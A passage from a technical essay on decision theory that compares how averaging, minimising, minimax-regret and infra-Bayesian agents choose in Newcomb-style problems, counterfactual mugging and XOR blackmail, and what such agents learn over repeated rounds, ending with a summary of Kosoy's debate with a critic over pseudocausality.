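Under the full-box rule, the agent changes its choice only when it divides by the probability of its observation. In the other three problems, it has already changed its choice by discarding the branches it didn't observe. In the mugging, heads has a probability of one half under either policy, so the division can't affect the ranking. The only reason to pay is in the tails branch, which the agent has discarded. In XOR blackmail, the discarded branches include those where a payer has termites but receives no letter. The division then produces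 the act-conditioned weights, so this agent pays as well.

The infra-Bayesian update with a shared divisor preserves the advance choice in all four cases.

### The rules compared

The next table shows what each rule chooses. Averaging uses the usual weights for the boxes and a weight above 0.01 on an accurate mugger. The plain minimising and regret rows allow every hypothesis discussed above except No-mega and certain termites.

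| Rule | Opaque box | Full-box rule | Empty-box rule | Mugging | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over predictors | One box | F1E2 | F2E1 | Pay | Refuse |
| Joint states, fixed weights | Two boxes | F2E2 | F2E2 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Joint states, act-conditioned weights | One box | F2E2 | F2E2 | Refuse | Pay |
| Minimising | Two boxes | Tie: F1E2, F2E2 | F2E2 | Refuse | Refuse |
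| Minimising, predictor known to be accurate | One box | Tie: F1E2, F2E2 | F2E1 | Pay | Refuse |
| Minimax regret | One box | F1E2 | F2E1 | Pay | Refuse |

Fixed weights match the best advance policy only in XOR blackmail, the one problem here in which the policy doesn't affect the large gain or loss. Act-conditioned weights match it only for the opaque box, where the agent observes nothing before choosing and its act is good evidence of a state that depends on its policy. Fixed weights always ignore the correlation between act and state, and act-conditioned weights always use it, whether or not the state depends on the policy.

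Plain minimising fails when the agent must give something up and its set includes a predictor that would give nothing in return. It does well in XOR blackmail because the cautious choice is also the cheaper one. When the agent knows that the predictor is accurate, the only remaining failure is the tie under the full-box rule, so most of these failures come from the hypotheses in the set rather than from how infra-Bayesianism represents a prediction.

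Averaging over predictors gives the best advance choice in every column, but that is also the standard it is built on. Its success in the mugging therefore won't persuade anyone who rejects that standard. The result in XOR blackmail is more persuasive, because causal theorists also think the agent should refuse, and averaging recommends refusing while still recommending one-boxing.

Minimax regret has the same row as averaging and needs no weights, but a contrary predictor can easily change its choice. If the agent considers No-mega possible, however unlikely, the largest regret for paying rises to $10,000, while the largest regret for refusing remains $4,950. The agent then refuses to pay the mugger, although an averaging agent would pay unless it gave No-mega a probability of about one third or more.

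## What each agent learns over repeated rounds

An agent that meets the same predictor many times can use earlier rounds to work out which predictor it faces. What it sees in those rounds depends on its own policy. With an opaque box, and an accurate predictor that never errs, the agent finds the following in the large box after choosing:

| Act | Accurate | Always-fill | Always-empty |
|---|---|---|---|
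| Take one box | Full | Full | Empty |
| Take both boxes | Empty | Full | Empty |

A one-boxer can't tell the accurate predictor from always-fill, and a two-boxer can't tell it from always-empty, however many rounds they play. After a full box, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each hypothesis h by q(h, π), the chance of a full box under h given the agent's policy π in that round. After an empty box, it multiplies the weight by 1 − q(h, π). If two hypotheses give the same chance of a full box, the ratio of their weights doesn't change.

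In the transparent version, the two rows describe policies. On seeing a full box, F1E2 takes one box and F2E2 takes both. Each takes both boxes on seeing an empty one, so the record of acts and payoffs from such a round is the same under either policy. The agent therefore has to remember its policies as well as its acts, because an empty box rules out the accurate predictor if the policy was F1E2 but not if it was F2E2.

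### One trial with an opaque box

Suppose the box is opaque and the agent gives weights of 0.5 each to the accurate and always-empty predictors. An agent that averages over predictors values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $1,000, so it takes one box and learns in a single round which predictor it faces. In every later round, it takes one box if the first was full and both if it was empty. Its expected total over 100 rounds is $50,049,500. An agent that always takes both boxes earns $100,000, finds the opaque box empty all 100 times and still has weights of 0.5 at the end.

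The prospect of later rounds makes a trial worthwhile even for a sceptical agent. If a is the weight on the accurate predictor and there are n rounds to play, one trial is better than permanent two-boxing when

a > K/(nM − (n − 1)K)

For one round this is the earlier threshold of one in a thousand. For 100 rounds it is about one in 100,000.

Distinguishing an accurate predictor from organisers who always fill the box costs more. An agent starts with weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. After it takes one box and finds it full, its weights are 2/3 on accurate and 1/3 on always-fill. It could then take both boxes once to test which is true. The test costs $999,000 if the predictor is accurate, but if the organisers always fill the box, the agent gains $1,000 in that round and every later one. The test is worth running only if more than 1,998 rounds remain, including the test round.

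If the predictor makes mistakes, the agent may need more than one round to learn which predictor it faces. Suppose the agent in the first example faces either always-empty or a predictor that errs 1 per cent of the time. After one-boxing and finding nothing, it still gives the fallible predictor a weight of about 1 per cent. That is above the threshold for one-boxing, so it one-boxes again, and a second empty box reduces the weight to about one in 10,000.

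Repetition also separates a mixture of perfect and inattentive predictors from a single predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time, although the two gave the same values in a single round. After one empty box, a one-boxer facing the mixture knows that the box will always be empty and should start taking both, whereas a one-boxer facing the single predictor should attribute the empty box to chance and keep one-boxing.

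A causal agent learns nothing useful from such trials if the predictor judges it afresh each round, because it would take both boxes whatever it learned. But suppose the predictor relies on past behaviour and fills the box whenever the agent took one box in the previous round. One-boxing then costs $1,000 but puts $1 million in the box next round, so a causal agent takes one box in every round except the last. If the predictor can also foresee that the agent will take both boxes in the last round, it will leave the box empty in that round whatever happened earlier. One-boxing in the round before then gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

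### Why the minimising agent never looks

An agent that minimises over the accurate and always-empty predictors together compares a worst case of $0 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, so it takes both. It does the same when the problem is repeated. Two-boxing guarantees $1,000 a round, while a policy that tries one box in the first round guarantees $1,000 less in total, because the agent never recovers that loss under always-empty. The agent therefore two-boxes forever, and since every empty box it finds is consistent with both predictors, it has no reason to reconsider. Over 1,000 rounds, trying one box first would lower the guarantee by an average of $1 a round, but one-boxing could earn the agent $999,000 more a round if the predictor is accurate.

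If the agent keeps the two predictors as separate weighted hypotheses, it has nothing to minimise over and runs the same trial as an agent that averages.

Infra-Bayesianism's measure of learning is another reason to keep the two predictors in separate hypotheses. A hypothesis can be a set of environments, and the agent's regret under it is the highest payoff any policy could guarantee minus the payoff the agent's own policy guarantees. An agent learns a class of hypotheses if its average regret under each one goes to zero as the run gets longer. Under the hypothesis that the predictor is accurate, permanent two-boxing has a regret of $999,000 a round, so an agent that has to learn this hypothesis must run the trial. If one set contains both predictors, permanent two-boxing has no regret, and an agent can meet the standard without finding out anything about the predictor.

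With a transparent box, F1E2 and F2E2 earn the same under always-empty, so the trial does not lower the agent's earnings in that case. The minimising agent therefore has no reason either to avoid the trial or to run it.

Some hypotheses can't be learned by any agent. Suppose one predictor watches only the first round, then fills the box forever if the agent took one box and leaves it empty forever if the agent took both. A second predictor does the reverse. Whatever the agent does first, it makes a permanent mistake under one of the two predictors. Learning theorists call this a trap, and infra-Bayesianism handles traps no better than classical theory does.

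### When the predictor is not among the hypotheses

Infra-Bayesianism has an advantage when the agent's hypotheses don't include the real predictor. Suppose the box is opaque and the organisers fill it every other round, regardless of who is playing. The agent considers only predictors that fill the box with some fixed probability, independently each round. The agent should take both boxes.

But a learner could take one box for as long as the boxes have strictly alternated, full then empty, and take both once the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis the agent considers, the pattern soon breaks, so this policy costs little more than $2,000 in total on average, and the learner counts as successful by the usual standard. The real organisers never break the pattern, however, so the learner loses $1,000 a round forever.

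An infra-Bayesian agent can include the partial hypothesis that every odd-numbered box is full, which leaves the even-numbered boxes unspecified. The worst case under this hypothesis is that the even-numbered boxes are all empty, which is the alternating pattern. The habit would cost $1,000 a round in that case, so a learner with low regret can't have it.

This protection is limited. If the real pattern also filled some of the even-numbered boxes, it would no longer be the worst case, because each of those boxes would give the agent a million dollars. A habit that misfired only on that pattern wouldn't lower the agent's guarantee, so the learner could keep it.

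Partial hypotheses can also describe a predictor that the agent can't model in full. For example, a predictor with little computing power might simulate the agent, but stop and predict two-boxing if the simulation takes too long. The agent can learn that if it uses little computation and takes one box, that box will be full. This knowledge is enough to guarantee a million dollars a round, even if the agent doesn't know how the predictor works.

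### Learning what each act pays

Standard learning programs estimate the payoff of each act. They need no hypotheses about the predictor, and they can learn to take one box in the opaque problem. If the predictor predicts each act with 99 per cent accuracy, a program's estimates approach $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

With transparent boxes, the program keeps a separate payoff estimate for each combination of observation and act. When the box is full, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,001,000, though the program can only two-box with a full box if the predictor has made a mistake. When the box is empty, one-boxing pays $0 and two-boxing pays $1,000. The program therefore learns to take both boxes in either case (F2E2). The predictor predicts this and leaves the box empty 99 per cent of the time, so the program averages $11,000 a round. It would have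 averaged $990,010 with F1E2, which means one-boxing only when the box is full.

All four estimates are correct, but the program has no estimate of how often each policy leads to a full box. In the opaque problem, the contents of the box are part of the payoff that follows the act, so the estimate for that act includes them. In the transparent problem, the program sees the contents first and treats them as the situation in which it has to act. A Bayesian agent loses the same information when it divides by the probability of what it has seen.

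If the predictor never errs and foresees even the program's random experiments, the million-dollar box is empty whenever the program takes both boxes. The program therefore gets no data on taking both when that box is full, and its estimate of the payoff for doing so never changes. A program with a low initial estimate keeps taking one box and earns a million dollars a round. One that starts with an estimate of $2,000,000 plans to take both, so it rarely sees a full box.

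### Ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues give a general account of where such programs can end up in environments where both what happens next and the reward can depend on the agent's policy as well as its act. One of their examples is a self-driving car. If a single car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers don't know about it, and careful driving looks safe and only slightly slower. If every car of that type is known to be careful, other drivers cut in front of them, and journeys take much longer.

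Let q_π(a | s) be the expected discounted future reward when an agent with policy π takes act a in situation s. The policy is ratifiable if, in every situation, it gives positive probability only to acts that maximise q_π(a | s).

The theorem applies to a program that satisfies two conditions. First, the probability that it picks an act with a top or nearly top estimate must approach 1 as learning goes on. Second, if its policy settles down, its estimates must approach the true values for that policy. Any policy such a program settles on is ratifiable in every situation the program meets infinitely often. This is because if the final policy kept selecting an inferior act, that act's estimate would eventually be lower than a better act's, and the program would move away from the policy.

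In Transparent Newcomb, this excludes the best policy, F1E2, when the predictor fills the box with the same probability that the agent's policy gives to one-boxing on a full box. An agent with F1E2 always sees a full box and would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so the program can't settle on that policy.

Bell and colleagues call this condition strong ratifiability, and they prove a weaker result for programs that stop experimenting. If the estimates are accurate only for acts the program keeps trying, the acts its final policy selects must be equally good, but untried acts may be better. Any policy that never randomises, including one-boxing, meets this weaker condition. A program that stopped experimenting early could remain a successful one-boxer because it never found out that taking both boxes pays more.

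The theorem limits which policies a program can settle on but doesn't guarantee that it will settle. If the environment responds continuously to the policy, a strongly ratifiable policy always exists, but the program may not reach it. In Death in Damascus, the traveller's only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A program that takes its top-rated act except for occasional experiments never chooses evenly, so its preferred city keeps changing. Programs whose choice probabilities rise smoothly with their estimates do better. In simulations of a version with unequal payoffs, they reliably found the right mixture if their randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three acts in which programs of this kind almost surely never settle.

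An agent could remedy this by learning the value of whole policies. It could adopt each of the four policies for a few rounds and compare the results, and against an accurate predictor it would soon prefer F1E2. This becomes impractical in larger problems, since two acts and 20 possible observations give more than a million policies that don't randomise.

### A predictor that sometimes fills the box by mistake

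Under the full-box rule, the infra-Bayesian agent was indifferent between F1E2 and F2E2, because it could never expose a predictor that wrongly expected F2E2. This changes if the predictor fills the box with probability ε > 0 for agents it expects to take both boxes, and is otherwise accurate.

This calculation uses the version of the theory that removes the probability of contradictory outcomes. Loss runs from 0 for the best payoff ($1,001,000) to 1 for no payoff, so $1,000,000 is a loss of about 0.001 and $1,000 a loss of about 0.999.

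Let ε be 0.1. The worst case for F2E2 is that the predictor expects it. The box is then empty nine times in ten, for a loss of 0.999, and full one time in ten, for a loss of 0, so the expected loss is 0.899. The worst case for F1E2 is that the predictor wrongly expects F2E2. Nine times in ten the box is empty and the agent takes both boxes, as predicted, for a loss of 0.999. One time in ten the box is full and the agent takes only one. This contradicts the prediction, so the probability of that outcome disappears and adds nothing to the loss. The expected loss is again 0.899.

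F1E2 and F2E2 no longer tie over two rounds. F2E2's average loss per round is still 0.899. For F1E2, a contradiction in either round makes the whole history impossible, including any loss from the other round. A predictor that is wrong both times avoids a contradiction only if the box is empty both times, which has a probability of 0.81, so the expected loss per round is 0.81 × 0.999, or about 0.809. A predictor that is wrong only once causes a smaller expected loss.

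Extending the calculation to longer runs gives these worst-case losses per round:

| Rounds | F1E2 | F2E2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
| 2 | 0.809 | 0.899 |
| 10 | 0.348 | 0.899 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 0.899 |
| 9,000 or more | 0.001 | 0.899 |

In the run of 100 rounds, the worst predictor is wrong about nine times, since more mistakes would make a contradiction too likely. Beyond about 9,000 rounds, a predictor that makes even one mistake harms the agent less than one that makes none, and the worst-case loss is the 0.001 that F1E2 actually incurs with this predictor.

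With an infinite reward for contradictions, the agent wouldn't need the extra rounds. Any chance of exposing the predictor rules out the wrong prediction, so F1E2 is worth $1,000,000 in a single round and F2E2 is worth $101,000.

The number of rounds needed grows as the predictor improves. If the predictor fills the box by mistake only once in a million rounds, the worst-case loss for F1E2 falls from 0.999 to 0.998 over 1,000 rounds. If it never errs, the tie lasts forever. This partly answers the complaint that pseudocausality draws an arbitrary line between a predictor that errs very rarely and one that never errs, because the distinction is sharp only in the limit and makes hardly any difference to an agent with a limited number of rounds.

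### Optimality in the limit

A theorem of infra-Bayesianism connects these results to pseudocausality, the condition that no worse policy can imitate the best one in everything it actually does. The theorem compares two things. One is the real problem, in which the predictor is right about the policy. The other is the agent's model of the repeated problem, in which every round begins with an unknown hard-coded prediction and contradictions remove probability. Losses in later rounds count for slightly less, so that the total loss is

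(1 − γ) Σ γᵏ L_k

where L_k is the loss in round k and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the agent cares about an ever longer future.

If the problem is pseudocausal, the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches the lowest expected loss in the real problem as γ approaches 1. The theorem also shows that any family of policies, one for each γ, that becomes optimal for the model in this limit also becomes optimal for the real problem.

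The opaque problem, the empty-box rule, counterfactual mugging, XOR blackmail and the noisy full-box rule all meet the condition, but the full-box rule without noise doesn't. The theorem describes what is best for an agent that already has the right model. A learner that starts with many hypotheses must also have this model among them and be able to learn the whole class. The theorem gives no general figure for how many rounds the learning takes.

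### Is success without noise too much to ask?

The failure without noise led to an argument between Kosoy and a critic in an online discussion of a critical review of infra-Bayesianism. The critic thought the infinite reward for contradictions was artificial. A theorist who wants the agent to ignore certain cases could cross them out, instead of giving them infinite value so that the minimum ignores them. On this view, the method's results only reflect what the theorist assumed, and the failure in Transparent Newcomb shows this.

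Kosoy replied that the theory no longer needs the infinite reward, and that the critic had missed a more important point. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume that the agent knows how the world works, whereas a real agent has to learn this. A classical learner succeeds in the original Newcomb problem but fails in some other repeated problems of this kind, and an infra-Bayesian learner provably reaches the best reward in those that are pseudocausal. The critic agreed that ignoring learning was a weakness of the older theories.

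Kosoy leaned towards the view that agents shouldn't be expected to solve problems that are not pseudocausal. A learner that sees something impossible under a hypothesis has to discard that hypothesis and act on the others, so it can't also follow the policy that the discarded hypothesis recommends for that observation. She thought an agent that did so would be "too updateless", and she was willing to give up some consistency between plans and acts to keep the ability to learn. The critic had "higher expectations from learning agents" and wanted them to solve such problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that this was provably impossible.

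Her argument describes the two-boxer's position well. An agent with F2E2 that sees a full box has refuted the hypothesis of a perfect, accurate predictor, and it would be strange to go on acting as if that hypothesis were true. But an agent with F1E2 expects a full box from an accurate predictor, so seeing one gives it no reason to discard the hypothesis. It can still learn from what it sees. An agent that averages over predictors and starts with F1E2 finds a full box in the first round and rules out the always-empty predictor.

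The infra-Bayesian agent can't learn this from its model, because the model allows any prediction at the start of every round. After a thousand full boxes, the worst case for the next round is still that the predictor expects F2E2 and leaves the box empty. The failure therefore seems to come from how the model represents the predictor rather than from a general limit on learning. An agent that tried out whole policies would also find F1E2. Kosoy acknowledges that such trial and error is easy to design for problems that infra-Bayesian agents should handle, but she thinks it misses the point, since a good learner should exploit regularities in the world. Any impossibility theorem would have to cover a broad class of problems, not just this one.

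Kosoy later corrected herself about infra-Bayesian physicalism, a branch of the theory in which hypotheses describe the physical world and the computations running in it, including the agent's own. Pseudocausality isn't quite the right test of fairness there. She said a physicalist agent would take one box in a straightforward version of the repeated full-box problem without noise.

She gave two examples in which such an agent might still differ from an updateless one. In the first, the agent presses button A or button B and then plays Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills the box only if the agent would take one box after pressing either button. An updateless agent takes one box, but a physicalist agent might take both, because it doesn't regard the version that pressed the other button as itself and so can't count on what that version would do.

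In the second, a light is always red, but the predictor fills the box if the agent would take one box after seeing green and pressing at least one of the buttons. An updateless agent plans to take one box on green and both on red, so it finds the box full and takes both. A physicalist agent might plan to take both boxes whatever the colour, because if it remembered seeing green, it would conclude that it had to revise all its assumptions about the world. Kosoy's earlier argument about impossible observations also applies to this agent, although the agent can handle the full box.
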